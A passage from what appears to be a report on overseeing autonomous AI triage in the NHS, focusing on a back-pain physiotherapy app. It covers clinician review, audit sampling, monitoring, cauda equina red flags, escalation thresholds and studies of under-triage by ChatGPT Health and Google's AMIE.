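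Reviewers can catch a wrong decision based on accurate information, such as booking a routine appointment for a patient whose answers point to a stroke. They are worse at noticing that the AI missed a question or that the patient answered one incorrectly, because they see only the record. They can phone the patient, but they need a reason in the record to do so.

At 1,000 assessments a week and five minutes each, reviewing every case takes about 83 clinician hours. That is more than two full-time clinicians, before allowing for leave, breaks and training. They also have to be on duty when patients ask for help. At Healthdirect, 69% of encounters take place outside business hours, according to The Medical Republic. If a service reviews only on weekdays, a patient who writes on Friday evening would wait until Monday and would not get a same-day assessment. Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout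 of app AI triage tool* points out that NHS England has not published whether the App tool reduced the pilot practice's overall workload, which is the information a practice most needs if a clinician reviews every case.

Some services supervise even more closely. Patients of Alan, a health company, can choose to chat with an AI called Mo, and a general practitioner must rate each of its replies within 15 minutes. The doctor can edit a reply or take over the conversation, and writes the patient a summary at the end. Alan excludes high-risk conversations. Researchers at Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital, also used live supervision when they tested a conversational AI with patients. Live review can stop a bad answer within minutes, but a doctor must be available for each conversation.

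### Google's test of review before advice

In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tried to remove that bottleneck by separating the interview from the doctor's review. They adapted AMIE, Google's experimental medical chatbot, to interview patients by text without giving a diagnosis or advice. A second component checked each reply and rewrote any that contained advice. AMIE then drafted a clinical note and a message to the patient. A doctor read both alongside the full transcript, edited them, and either approved the message or asked for a follow-up consultation.

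Actors played each of 60 scripted cases three times, once with the AI, once with a primary care doctor early in independent practice, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human interviewers also had to withhold advice. Twenty experienced doctors then reviewed the cases without knowing who had done each interview, and 19 other doctors rated the results.

| | AI | Early-career doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
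|---|---|---|---|
| Red-flag items covered in the interview | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| Correct condition ranked first | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Reviewer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80% | 93.3% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 20% | 16.7% |
| Raters approved of the overall result after review | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

An automatic rater, not a doctor, scored the second row. Everyone's results in the first row are less alarming than they look, because each script listed ten red-flag items and a good clinician would not normally ask about all of them.

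The AI did better than the clinicians in most respects, but the reviewers added little to its work. Their edits improved its diagnoses in 4 of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. The raters approved of the reviewer's decision in only half of the AI's cases, and in 26 they thought the reviewer had not edited the message appropriately. Review took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation, though the consultation times came from an earlier study. At that ratio, reviewing a ten-minute consultation would take six minutes, and the 83 hours calculated above would become 100.

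These results do not show that review is useless. The reviewers had no training in the task and could only send a message or ask for a follow-up. Many of their edits raised the urgency or added safety advice, which the rating scales captured poorly. Good drafts also leave less room for improvement, and the researchers suggest that part of the pattern may be regression to the mean, in which unusually good results tend to look more ordinary when measured again.

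In the researchers' qualitative analysis, reviewers consistently corrected factual errors in the AI's notes, which they could check against the transcript. The AI's notes contained invented or misremembered details about as often as the clinicians' notes did. In one case, the AI missed pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. On this evidence, it would be sensible for reviewers to focus on checking the facts against the transcript and judging the urgency, and to spend less effort rewording the diagnosis.

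The study was a simulation with actors, and Google's parent company funded it and employs the authors. The patients could not deteriorate, and no reviewer was working through a heavy daily caseload. The study is good evidence that this kind of review can work as a process, but weak evidence about how many dangerous errors it would stop.

### Automation bias

Reviewing AI decisions all day is monotonous. If 5 of every 1,000 assessments contain a dangerous error, a reviewer who spends five minutes on each case will encounter one every 17 hours or so on average, and should approve almost all the others. People in this position tend to accept a machine's answer without checking it properly, which researchers call automation bias. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Medicine*, a paper on trustworthy medical AI, asks for checks against it, and the Chartered Society of Physiotherapy's *Artificial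 Intelligence (AI) principles in action* warns of over-reliance on AI in a passage about research.

Healthdirect's nurses in Australia disagreed with the AI in about one case in six, and Google's doctors saw a clinically significant reason to edit the AI's message in nearly half of theirs, so neither group approved everything. But Google's doctors knew they were in a study, and frequent edits do not prove that they caught the errors that mattered. Neither figure measures the share of wrong answers that reviewers accepted, which would require knowing which answers were wrong.

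Those who favour human review reply that automation bias depends on how the work is organised. Vedadi and colleagues cite research linking over-reliance to training, how software presents its confidence and the explanations it gives. They also point to breast screening, where AI support has cut the reading workload without reducing the number of cancers detected. Reading a scan differs from reading a chat transcript, so the comparison is limited, but it shows that a well-designed combination of clinician and AI can work.

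A provider can do several things to keep reviewers alert:

- Ask the reviewer to rate the urgency before seeing the AI's rating. This makes each case slower, so a provider might do it for one case in five.
- Plant test cases with known errors among the real ones. With ten a week, a provider would have 100 results after ten weeks, and if reviewers caught 70, it would know that its safeguard misses about three errors in ten.
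- Record how long each approval takes. A reviewer who approves a long transcript in 15 seconds has not read it.
- Limit the length of reviewing shifts and mix in other clinical work.

Another approach is for clinicians to check only some of the AI's recommendations. *Explainability and Human Oversight for AI-Generated Exercise Guidance in Digital Healthcare*, a 2026 review, suggests sorting recommendations into those the software can release with standard safeguards, those a clinician must confirm, and those that trigger an escalation. Clinicians then see fewer cases, and a larger share of those cases need their attention. But the software does the sorting, so clinicians never see a case it wrongly marks as safe.

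### Reviewing decisions afterwards

In an autonomous service such as Flok's, any review happens after the patient receives the decision. McMillan reports the company's claim that this lets it grow much faster than services that need a clinician to confirm each decision. A rough calculation supports this claim. The software has at least six occasions to make a decision during a six-session course, and reviewing every session for 1,000 patients would take 500 hours at five minutes each, which could cancel much of the saving. According to UKNIP, the Royal College of Nursing supports AI triage but wants qualified professionals to keep the final decision.

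Reviewing every case afterwards takes the same 83 hours a week as reviewing it beforehand. The patient does not have to wait, but a dangerous error may harm them before a clinician finds it. A clinician who reads Tuesday's cases on Wednesday morning may still be in time to help a patient with early cauda equina syndrome, the emergency in the hazard log above. A monthly audit could protect only later patients.

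Reviewing a 10% sample takes about 8 hours a week. Healthdirect audits a sample of its nurses' calls but does not state the sample size. An audit is a second check in a service with a nurse on each call, but it may be the only check in an autonomous service.

Suppose again that 5 of the week's 1,000 assessments contain a dangerous error. A random 10% sample has a 90% chance of missing any one of them, so it would miss all five in about 59% of weeks (0.9⁵). The chance of finding none over four weeks is about 12%, but by then 20 patients would have had a dangerous error in their assessments, and the sample would include about two of them on average. These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every dangerous error she reads. If she recognises 70%, the chance of finding none in the first week rises to about 70%.

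If reviewers find no errors in an audit of *n* randomly chosen cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At that error rate, a sample of *n* cases would be clean only about 5% of the time. If the rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and setting that equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large.

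| Clean cases in a row | True error rate could still be | Weeks at 100 reviews a week |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 in 1,000 | 1 |
| 600 | 5 in 1,000 | 6 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 30 |

The count should start again after any update that could change the decisions. By the same rule, even if clinicians had thoroughly checked all of the 1,000 or so patients in Flok's staff pilots and found no missed red flags, the true rate of missed red flags could still have been nearly 3 in 1,000.

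### Choosing which cases to review

Reviewers can find more errors in the same time by checking cases where errors are likely. For a back-pain service, these might include older patients, people who changed an answer about numbness, people who answered "not sure" more than once, and people who contacted a GP or hospital within a week of the assessment. Cases that only just passed the software's threshold for acceptance are also worth checking.

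Suppose, with invented numbers, 200 of the 1,000 weekly cases have at least one such feature and reviewers still read 100 cases. The table shows the chance that they miss all five dangerous errors.

| How reviewers choose the 100 cases | Four of the five errors are in the high-risk group | None of the errors is in the high-risk group |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all 1,000 | 59% | 59% |
| 70 from the high-risk group, 30 from the rest | 17% | 83% |
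| 90 from the high-risk group, 10 from the rest | 9% | 94% |

Targeting cuts the risk of a useless audit from 59% to 9% if the provider has guessed correctly where the errors are, but makes the audit worse than a random one if it has guessed wrong. The audit in the middle row gives up some of the gain to keep a reasonable number of ordinary cases. Those 30 cases are also the only ones that can reveal a kind of error nobody expected, such as a mistaken rule that affects fit 30-year-olds.

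A provider should report the high-risk and random cases separately. Errors will be more common among the high-risk cases than in the service as a whole, so combining the two groups would make the software look worse than it is. The rule of three applies to the random cases, and at 30 a week it would take 20 weeks to review 600.

For an autonomous service of this size, it seems reasonable for clinicians to review every case for the first few thousand patients, then review high-risk cases and a random sample each day. They would return to full review after a serious error or a major update. The table shows the staff time each arrangement needs per 1,000 assessments, assuming ten minutes for a nurse's call and five for a review.

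| Arrangement | Errors it can catch | When | Clinician hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician decides with AI help | Wrong conclusions, missing questions, misunderstood answers | During the call | About 167 |
| Call handler follows the engine | Misunderstood answers, obvious distress | During the call | Few, but about 167 call-handler hours |
| Review of every case before advice | Wrong conclusions, gaps visible in the record | Before the patient acts | About 83 |
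| Review of every case after advice | The same | Hours or days later | About 83 |
| Review of a 10% sample after advice | Common errors; rare ones only by luck or good targeting | Days or weeks later | About 8 |

### Monitoring a live service

Audits look at individual decisions, so a provider also needs a few numbers that show quickly when the whole service has changed, such as the share of patients the software accepts. If it normally accepts 92% of 1,000 patients a week, as it did in the Lothian staff pilot, chance alone will rarely move the weekly figure outside the range of about 89% to 95%. A week at 97% would almost certainly mean that the patients, the wording of a question or the software had changed.

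The acceptance rate will not reveal rare errors, however. If the software began accepting five patients a week who belonged in hospital, the rate would rise by half a percentage point, well within normal variation. To find such errors, the provider has to check what happened to patients afterwards. It could count how many went to A&E within two weeks, and how many had a diagnosis of fracture, infection, cancer or cauda equina syndrome within three months. Most of this information is in hospital and GP records that the provider doesn't hold. The plan for the Lothian patient pilot was to combine Flok's data with data from the health board's analysts, and a contract should require that kind of link from the first day.

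Other useful figures include:

- the share of patients who abandon the assessment, and at which question;
- the share of decisions that clinicians overrule, by reviewer and by type of case;
- the number of cases waiting for review and the age of the oldest;
- the same rates for different age groups, and for people who use the app with help.

A service may see only 20 people over 75 in a week, so the provider should combine several weeks of cases before drawing any conclusion about this age group.

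The service may also fail completely. Gallacher told ITPro that while NHS 24 was introducing its new platform, an outage at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, affected technology that the platform used. Call centre staff can fall back on paper and their own knowledge, but an app with no staff behind it stops working. The provider should monitor whether patients can complete an assessment and display a phone number that still works if the software fails.

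Some monitoring should come from outside the company. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Medicine* recommends that independent professional bodies monitor higher-risk AI after launch, much as they recertify doctors. Healthdirect arranged a review by the Australian Institute of Health Innovation two years after it introduced its AI. The institute had helped test the shortlisted products before Healthdirect chose one, so it knew the system well but had already formed a view of it.

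### Testing again after an update

An update that fixes one question can break another. With a rule-based engine like Flok's, the provider can replay several thousand past assessments through the old and new versions and compare the decisions. If 40 of 10,000 differ, a clinician can read all 40 in a little over three hours and decide whether each change is an improvement. The replay can't show how patients would answer a reworded question, because past patients answered the old wording, so real people need to try the new one.

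If a product is built on another company's language model, an update to that model can change the product without any action by the provider. The provider should insist on a fixed version, or on notice of updates and time to test them.

For larger changes, the new version can first run alongside the old one, with only clinicians seeing its decisions. The provider can then offer it in one place before offering it everywhere. Healthdirect did something similar when it introduced its AI engine. It ran a pilot in one state in 2022, trained its nurses, used their feedback to improve the system, and extended it nationally in 2023. It put the engine online only after a further clinical assessment.

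### Incidents, and when to stop

The first person to discover a missed emergency is often an A&E doctor who doesn't know the patient was using an AI service. The service's entry in the patient's record should therefore be easy to recognise and include a contact for reporting problems. In England, staff can record the event on the NHS's national system for patient safety events. Anyone can report a suspected device fault to the MHRA through its Yellow Card scheme, and the manufacturer is legally required to report serious incidents. A useful report includes the software version, the patient's answers, the decision and the time of each step. Reports of near misses, where a patient or clinician caught the error in time, are just as valuable and far more common.

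After a serious incident, the provider should search for other patients who took the same path through the software. If a mistaken rule caused the incident, one injured patient may mean that 30 more are at risk.

The provider and commissioner should agree before launch what will make them restrict or stop the service, because after an incident both have reasons to keep it running. There is little national guidance yet. Shaw and colleagues plan to set out a monitoring framework by the end of January 2027, and one of their questions is what evidence should inform a decision to discontinue an AI triage service. Until then, a contract could include conditions like these invented ones:

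| What happens | Immediate response | Who can order it |
|---|---|---|
| The software accepts a patient whose own answers included a red flag | Stop new assessments the same day; contact everyone who took the same path | The clinical safety officer of either party |
| A patient comes to serious harm and the cause is unclear | Clinicians review every decision before the patient gets it | The provider's clinical lead |
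| The acceptance rate leaves its normal range | Review all accepted cases from that week | The provider's clinical lead |
| The software changes without notice | Return to the previous version or stop | The commissioner |
| High-risk cases wait more than one working day for review | Limit new patients until reviewers catch up | The provider's clinical lead |

The first two rows differ because a bad outcome does not always mean the software made a mistake. If a patient reported numbness and the software still gave her exercises, the fault is clear and will recur. If she had no warning signs at the time and developed them two days later, a physiotherapist might have made the same decision. A rule that shut the service after every bad outcome would eventually send its patients back to the waiting list without making anyone safer, so the response should be graded. Graded responses need staff.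 Moving 1,000 weekly assessments to full review takes the 83 clinician hours that the service was saving, so the provider should name in advance the clinicians who would do it. If it cannot, the service will have to stop, and patients halfway through a course will need someone else to treat them.

The same document should allow the service to reopen only after the parties have found the cause of the failure, tested the corrected version on the failed case and similar ones, and obtained the agreement of a clinician from outside the company.

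## Setting the rules for sending a patient to a clinician

In an autonomous service, a clinician can help only the patients the software hands over, apart from the few whose cases turn up in an audit. The provider therefore has to decide before launch what makes the software stop and hand over a patient. The triggers should include a red flag, conflicting or missing answers, a patient outside the intended use, symptoms that worsen or fail to improve, a software decision with high uncertainty, and a request from the patient. Each trigger needs a rule precise enough for a programmer to write and a clinician to test. The rule must also specify where the patient goes, because someone with a fever and new back pain should not join the same queue as someone who would just prefer to talk to a person.

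### Red flags for back pain

Around 1% of people who see a GP about back pain have a serious condition, according to NHS Lothian's *Lumbar spine red flags*, a guide for local primary care clinicians. BMJ Best Practice, a clinical reference work, estimates that cauda equina syndrome, one of these conditions, affects 0.04% to 0.08% of primary care patients with low back pain, or 4 to 8 in 10,000.

NICE's guideline on low back pain does not cover cauda equina syndrome, so software that followed only that guideline would have no rule for it. The main source in England is the *National Suspected Cauda Equina Syndrome (CES) Pathway* (2023) from Getting It Right First Time (GIRFT), an NHS England programme that tries to reduce differences in care between hospitals. In *Interactive care pathway for cauda equina syndrome* (2025), NICE lists the GIRFT pathway as a decision-support tool for clinicians.

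GIRFT recommends sending a patient with back or leg pain straight to a hospital with an emergency MRI scanner if any symptom in the first row of the table below began within the past two weeks. Sciatica that suddenly affects both legs, or spreads from one to the other, is a warning sign, but a patient without the other symptoms needs an appointment within two weeks. The same applies to a patient whose cauda equina symptoms began more than two weeks ago and have not changed.

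The cancer and nerve entries come mostly from NHS Lothian's guide and its companion page, *Serious lumbar spine conditions*. Patient.info's *Low back pain and sciatica* supplies most of the fracture signs, and *Avoiding Misdiagnosis in Patients with Neurological Emergencies* supplies the infection signs. *Standardized Definition of Red Flags in Musculoskeletal Care*, a review of guidelines, adds steroid use and night pain.

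| Possible cause | Red flags |
|---|---|
| Cauda equina syndrome | Difficulty starting to urinate, or less feeling of the flow; altered feeling around the anus or genitals; severe or worsening weakness in both legs; no sensation of a full rectum; new loss of erection, ejaculation or vaginal sensation |
| Fracture | A road accident or fall from a height; a minor injury or heavy lifting in someone with osteoporosis; sudden severe pain in the middle of the spine that eases on lying down; a visible step in the spine; steroid use |
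| Cancer in the spine | Previous cancer, especially of the breast, lung, gut, prostate, kidney or thyroid; unexplained weight loss; pain at night; tenderness at one spot on the spine; no improvement after four to six weeks of treatment |
| Cancer pressing on the spinal cord | In someone with known or strongly suspected cancer: severe, worsening pain, new difficulty walking, weak or numb limbs, bladder or bowel trouble |
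| Infection | Fever; a weakened immune system; injected drug use; a recent bloodstream or urinary infection; a recent procedure on the spine |
| Nerve damage from a disc | A foot that drops when walking; leg weakness that is getting worse |

An app cannot press on a vertebra or test leg strength by hand, but it can do much of the screening for cauda equina syndrome by asking good questions, provided patients understand them. GIRFT warns that a normal physical examination does not rule the syndrome out if the patient reports the symptoms, and it accepts an emergency referral after a telephone assessment. It also recommends a warning card for patients that lists twelve symptoms in everyday words, including a changed feeling when wiping with toilet paper. The card is available in 32 languages, whereas Flok's app works only in English.

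The evidence for relying on any single red flag is weak. *What is the diagnostic accuracy of red flags related to cauda equina* (2019), a systematic review, pooled studies that compared symptoms and signs with MRI scans. Each had a sensitivity of between 19% and 43%, so a rule that relied on any one of them would miss more than half of cases. Specificity was better, at 62% to 88%. In *The Reliability of Red Flags in Spinal Cord Compression* (2014), Raison, Alwan and colleagues studied 206 people admitted to one hospital with acute back pain. Bladder or bowel trouble had a sensitivity of 65%, and numbness in the saddle area only 27%.

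These figures may not hold for an app's users. Doctors order these scans mostly for patients they already suspect of having the syndrome, and *Characteristics and clinical features of cauda equina syndrome* cites studies in which 14% to 48% of such patients had it. Ordinary back-pain patients report bladder trouble less often, so the same question would probably raise fewer false alarms among them. It is harder to guess how many true cases the question would catch, since early cases may have milder symptoms.

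Services usually combine red flags, and accuracy depends heavily on how they combine them. *Diagnostic Utility of Red Flags for Detecting Spinal Malignancies* reports a study in which the combination of weight loss and previous cancer had a sensitivity of 2.5% and a specificity of 99.8%. Another combination (age over 50, previous cancer, weight loss and failure to improve) caught every cancer but had a specificity of only 60%. Presumably a patient needed only one of the four to be flagged. The same comparison isn't possible for spinal infection, which is so rare that *Red flags for the early detection of spinal infection* found no usable accuracy figures.

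### Turning each trigger into a rule

The rules below are invented, apart from the two-week limit, which is GIRFT's.

| Trigger | Rule | How it could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Red flag | "Yes" or "not sure" to any cauda equina question stops the session. If the symptom is new or worse within two weeks, or she can't date it, she goes to hospital now. If it is older and unchanged, she gets an urgent appointment | She does not recognise her symptom in the question |
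| Conflicting or missing answers | The software asks again in different words. If the conflict remains, or a red-flag question is still blank, a clinician phones the same day | She makes the same mistake twice |
| Outside the intended use | The software checks the limits at every session, not only the first | She describes hip pain as back pain |
| Worse, or no better | A new symptom brings back all the red-flag questions at once. No improvement by the fifth weekly session brings a clinician's review | She stops opening the app because it isn't helping |
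| Software unsure | If no rule fits, or the estimated risk is above a set limit, a clinician decides before treatment starts | The software is confident and wrong |
| Patient's request | Every screen has a button for reaching a person, and she need not give a reason | She doesn't want to be a nuisance |

The most common programming mistake with missing answers would be to treat a blank as a "no". A patient may skip the question about sexual function because she is embarrassed, so a blank is not evidence that she is well. Conflicting answers need similar care. If she reports numbness between her legs in the first session and denies it in the second, she may have recovered, or she may have misread the question either time. It is safer to act on the more serious answer until a person has spoken to her.

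The threshold for sending a patient to a clinician should be low when symptoms worsen. *Low back pain and sciatica overview* (NICE, 2021) advises clinicians to think about other diagnoses when a patient develops new or changed symptoms. *Can clinical presentation predict radiologically confirmed cauda equina syndrome* (Wood, Dunstan and colleagues, 2024), which reviewed 530 cases at one emergency department, suggests readily ordering a same-day scan for suspected cauda equina syndrome when symptoms become more severe, spread or change sides. An app that asks only for a pain score from 0 to 10 would not detect a change of side.

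Failure to improve is easier to overlook because no single event marks it. NHS Lothian treats a lack of improvement after four to six weeks as a possible sign of cancer, and Flok's usual course is six weekly sessions. A patient who is no better at the fifth session, four weeks after the first, has reached that point. In the 2023 staff pilots, 86% of participants reported an improvement, according to Health Innovation South East Scotland, so 14% did not. Yet Flok says that more than 98% of its patients have an entirely automated course of care. Flok may have advised those who did not improve to see a GP, and the survey may not have covered everyone. But a commissioner should ask what the software does when a patient reports the same pain every week.

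A request to see a person is the simplest trigger to program, and it can carry clinical information, since some patients ask because something feels wrong that the questions did not cover. Providers should count requests separately from clinical escalations. In Flok's Cambridgeshire pilot, 2% of patients went back to the trust for face-to-face care, and Health Innovation South East Scotland's *Initial Flok Health data revealed from Cambridgeshire Community Services NHS Trust pilot* describes them as "requiring or requesting" it. Without separate counts, it is unclear whether the 2% mainly reflects the software finding patients it could not treat or patients not liking the app.

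### How fixed rules and learned models fail

A fixed rule makes the same mistakes every time, but once someone finds a mistake, a programmer can correct it for everyone. If a rule counts days up to GIRFT's two-week limit, a patient whose numbness began 13 days ago goes to hospital and one whose numbness began 15 days ago gets an appointment, so someone who misremembers the date by two days can be sent to the wrong place. A rule also misses any pattern its designers left out. *Avoiding Misdiagnosis in Patients with Neurological Emergencies* cites a series of 32 people with cauda equina syndrome, of whom fewer than 20% had the textbook combination of sciatica in both legs, leg weakness, saddle numbness and loss of bladder or bowel control. A rule that required all four would have missed at least 26 of them.

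A learned model instead estimates how likely a serious condition is from patterns in past cases, and its designers choose the probability at which it sends the patient to a clinician. It may catch a patient who types that sitting on the toilet feels strange, even if nobody put that phrase on a list. Its failures are harder to find because they depend on the patient's wording, how many similar cases it learned from, and how closely current patients resemble those in its training data.

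Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool OpenAI launched in January 2026, showed suicide-crisis alerts more reliably in lower-risk cases than when a user described a specific plan for self-harm, the opposite of what a clinician would want. The tool also often named a dangerous finding in its explanation and then reassured the patient. A fixed rule can prevent this by sending the patient to a clinician whenever the tool identifies such a finding.

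The two kinds of software also handle uncertainty differently. A rule-based engine registers it only where its designers have provided for it, for instance when no branch fits the answers. A learned model can give a probability, but somebody has to check its accuracy. If the model gives each of 1,000 patients a 1-in-1,000 chance of cauda equina syndrome, about one of them should have it, but distinguishing that from a true rate of 1 in 300 would take several thousand patients. A chatbot's stated confidence is a poor substitute for a checked probability. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, warn that it changes with the prompt.

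A sensible design uses both fixed rules and the model. The rules cover the emergencies that clinicians already know about, and the model can add an escalation but never cancel one. The combination catches at least as many serious cases as the rules alone, but it also produces more false alarms.

### Where to set the threshold

Suppose that 10,000 people with back pain use a service and 4 of them have cauda equina syndrome, which is the lower end of the range BMJ Best Practice gives. The accuracy figures in this example are invented. At the less cautious setting, the software has a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 95%, so it flags 75% of the 4 true cases and 5% of the other 9,996 people. That is 4 × 0.75 + 9,996 × 0.05, or about 503 people.

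| | Less cautious: sensitivity 75%, specificity 95% | More cautious: sensitivity 100%, specificity 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Cauda equina cases found | 3 | 4 |
| Cases missed | 1 | 0 |
| Other patients flagged | About 500 | About 1,500 |
| Flagged patients per case found | About 168 | About 376 |
| Clinician time at ten minutes a call | About 84 hours | About 251 hours |

The more cautious setting finds one more person but requires about 1,000 extra calls, which take 167 clinician hours, or one minute per patient who used the service. That seems a reasonable use of time to spare somebody paralysis or lifelong incontinence, even before counting the legal costs. GIRFT found that the syndrome accounted for 23% of litigated spinal surgery claims in England.

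The answer changes if the software sends every flagged patient straight to A&E, because 1,500 people would then need an examination and many would need a scan. GIRFT wants an emergency scan done within four hours of the request, and the false alarms would make that harder for patients who do have the syndrome. A service can avoid this by setting two thresholds. The lower one prompts a call from a clinician, and the higher one, for clear symptoms such as new saddle numbness, sends the patient straight to hospital.

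The prevalence matters as much as the accuracy. At 8 cases in 10,000, the same 1,000 extra calls would find two more people instead of one. BMJ Best Practice gives a prevalence of 27 in 10,000 (0.27%) in secondary care, so a hospital clinic that moved its patients to the app might have reason to be more cautious than a GP practice.

A service cannot quickly measure its own sensitivity for a condition as rare as cauda equina syndrome. If it finds *n* cases out of *n*, the true sensitivity could still be as low as 0.05^(1/*n*), by the same reasoning as the rule of three. With four out of four, it could be as low as 47%. To show that sensitivity is at least 95%, a service would have to find 59 cases out of 59, and at 4 cases per 10,000 patients it would need to assess almost 150,000 patients to encounter that many. A commissioner who is told that an app is "highly sensitive" to the condition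 should ask how many real cases it has been tested on.

### What the early Lothian figures can and cannot show

The best-known escalation figures for an autonomous service come from the 2023 staff pilot in Lothian. Of the people who referred themselves, 97% got an automated triage outcome (92% were cleared the same day and 5% were sent elsewhere). The other 3% spoke to a Flok clinician, who cleared all but one of them.

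The number of Lothian patients behind these percentages is unpublished. Health Innovation South East Scotland gives only the total for the four pilot sites, more than 1,000 people. The 3% would be seven or eight people if Lothian had a quarter of them, and about 30 if it had nearly all of them. Pulse, a magazine for GPs, reported that Flok's results came from an unpublished evaluation. The later pilot among Lothian's patients, which NHS Lothian (2026) dates from July 2024 to April 2025, has separate results.

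Among the few patients for whom the software's assessment was uncertain, one needed urgent care, so sending those cases to a clinician was clearly worthwhile. But if between one in seven and one in 30 of the patients just beyond the threshold needed urgent care, a few of those just inside it may have needed it too. Reviewing the narrowly accepted cases would have shown whether they did, with little effort.

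The escalation rate depends on what people count as an escalation. In Lothian, 3% of patients spoke to one of Flok's clinicians and the software sent another 5% elsewhere, so 8% left the automated route at least briefly. Two providers can quote different rates for identical services, so a contract should define escalation.

Even a well-defined rate is almost useless for detecting missed emergencies. In the example of 10,000 patients, a service with a specificity of 95% flags about 5.04% of its patients if it catches all four cauda equina cases and about 5.00% if it catches none, a difference too small for anyone to notice. A low rate can mean that the software is accurate, but it can equally mean that the patients are healthy, the software asks too few questions, or its threshold is too lax.

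Flok's statement that it knows of no missed red flags also adds little on this point. At 4 cases per 10,000, a group of 1,000 patients has a 67% chance of including nobody with cauda equina syndrome, so software that accepted every applicant would probably have missed no cases in the pilots. The chance of having no cases was likely higher still among people well enough to be at work, and Future Care Capital's *NHS to launch physiotherapy clinic run by AI* (2024) also questions whether the results would hold for ordinary patients. Other serious causes are more common, so the pilots provide slightly more evidence about those.

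### Testing for under-triage on written cases

Because real emergencies are rare, researchers test triage software on written cases. In a study published in February 2026, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York tested ChatGPT Health on 60 cases they had written from 21 medical specialties. Three doctors decided how urgent each case was. The researchers varied each case in 16 ways, for example by changing the patient's race or adding someone who played down the symptoms, which made 960 conversations. According to Mount Sinai, ChatGPT Health handled textbook emergencies such as strokes well but rated more than half of the cases that needed emergency care as less urgent than they were.

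ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 answers (51.6%), but those answers came from only four written cases, according to Fraile Navarro and colleagues' analysis of the data that Ramaswamy's team released. These were the only cases for which "emergency department now" was the sole correct answer. Two described an asthma attack and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma cases in 28 of 32 answers and the diabetic cases in 5 of 32. This is a real weakness on one kind of asthma attack, but the evidence is too narrow to give a failure rate for emergencies in general.

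Fraile Navarro and colleagues also put the basic version of each case to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but could not test ChatGPT Health. Ramaswamy's team had made the tool answer with one of four letters, which stood for options ranging from staying at home to going to the emergency department, and had forbidden it to ask questions. Fraile Navarro's team changed the wording of the case, the form of the answer, or both. The table gives the results for the four emergencies.

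| How the case was written | Form of the answer | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| In a patient's words | Free text | 50% |
| In a patient's words | Letter only | 21% |

In the third row, two of the six AI models under test converted each answer into a letter on a scale. Every answer they marked as not urgent enough had recommended same-day care. The scale had no letter for that, so they chose the one for seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Most of the answers to these cases also included advice on when to go to hospital instead. A doctor who checked a sample of answers across all the cases, weighted towards hard ones, rated 20 of 23 as safe. The same doctor disagreed with the benchmark's answer that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department at once.

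Free-text answers can also make the results look better. In an earlier experiment by the same team, three models chose emergency care for an asthma case in 0, 4 and 6 of 25 attempts when picking from lettered options, but each recommended it all 25 times when answering in its own words. A commissioner given a triage accuracy figure should therefore also ask what form the questions and answers took, and whether it matches the product that patients will use.

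The two teams disagree about what written cases imply for real patients. The Medical Republic's *‘Dangerous’: ChatGPT Health fails to spot half of emergency cases* reports that Ramaswamy's team expects worse results in real use, because people leave out symptoms and misapply even correct advice. Fraile Navarro's team accepts that patients misreport, but points out that a real chatbot can ask them questions. In its experiment, 60% of the free-text answers depended on something the patient had yet to check or report, such as a blood sugar reading. Both arguments are sound, because written cases make the software look better by leaving out patients' mistakes and worse by preventing it from asking questions. Google's 2025 test of AMIE allowed a conversation, but with actors working from a script.

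Written cases can also include measurements, such as blood results, that a person at home with back pain usually lacks. In Fraile Navarro's study, the models' free-text answers received 76 over-triage and 34 under-triage ratings on cases with measurements, but 94 over-triage and 103 under-triage ratings on cases with symptoms alone. An average over both kinds of case would therefore probably understate the risk of under-triage for an app like Flok's.

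Patients and testers tap the same answers in a rule-based engine, so it will handle a real patient as it handled a written one who gave the same answers. But a written test cannot show whether a frightened patient with poor English would choose those answers. Written cases are therefore better at exposing a fault than at ruling one out. If the software gives exercises to a written patient who reports new saddle numbness, that is enough to show it is unsafe without a trial with real people.

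Tests on real patients also have problems. Painter, Leung and two other doctors evaluated Visiba Triage, an AI tool that ranks GP patients by urgency, at an NHS partnership with more than 12,000 patients. Clinicians disagreed with 4.17% of the tool's non-urgent ratings, which is 14 patients if the denominator is the 336 that the evaluators give. But 336 is also their total for patients of every urgency, and only about 246 of those had a non-urgent rating. Fourteen out of 246 would be nearly 6%. The clinicians could also see the AI's rating when they judged it, and the evaluators don't report what later happened to the patients whom both the AI and the clinicians had rated as non-urgent.

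## Getting an escalated patient seen in time

After a possible emergency is flagged, somebody still has to examine the patient, scan her and, if necessary, operate, and any of those steps can fail. HSSIB's *Timely detection and treatment of cauda equina syndrome* describes the case of a 32-year-old woman who had back and leg pain in February 2019. Her GP told her which symptoms should send her to hospital. As she left the GP surgery she thought she had been incontinent, so she went straight to A&E. The consultant there planned a scan within a week, and she had it four days later. That evening a doctor referred her to the regional spinal centre through an electronic system that did not alert anyone, and about three hours passed before a surgeon logged on and saw the referral. She reached the centre just over 12 hours after her scan and waited more than ten hours for the operation. She still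 had pain and nerve symptoms when the investigators wrote their report.

### The handover, in order

The simplest rule for an AI service is that the provider stays responsible for a patient until another service has accepted her. For a suspected emergency, the order could be this:

1. The software stops the session, tells the patient which hospital to go to and that she should leave now, and alerts the provider's duty clinician.
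2. The clinician phones her within 15 minutes to check that she has understood and can get there. She should not wait at home for the call.
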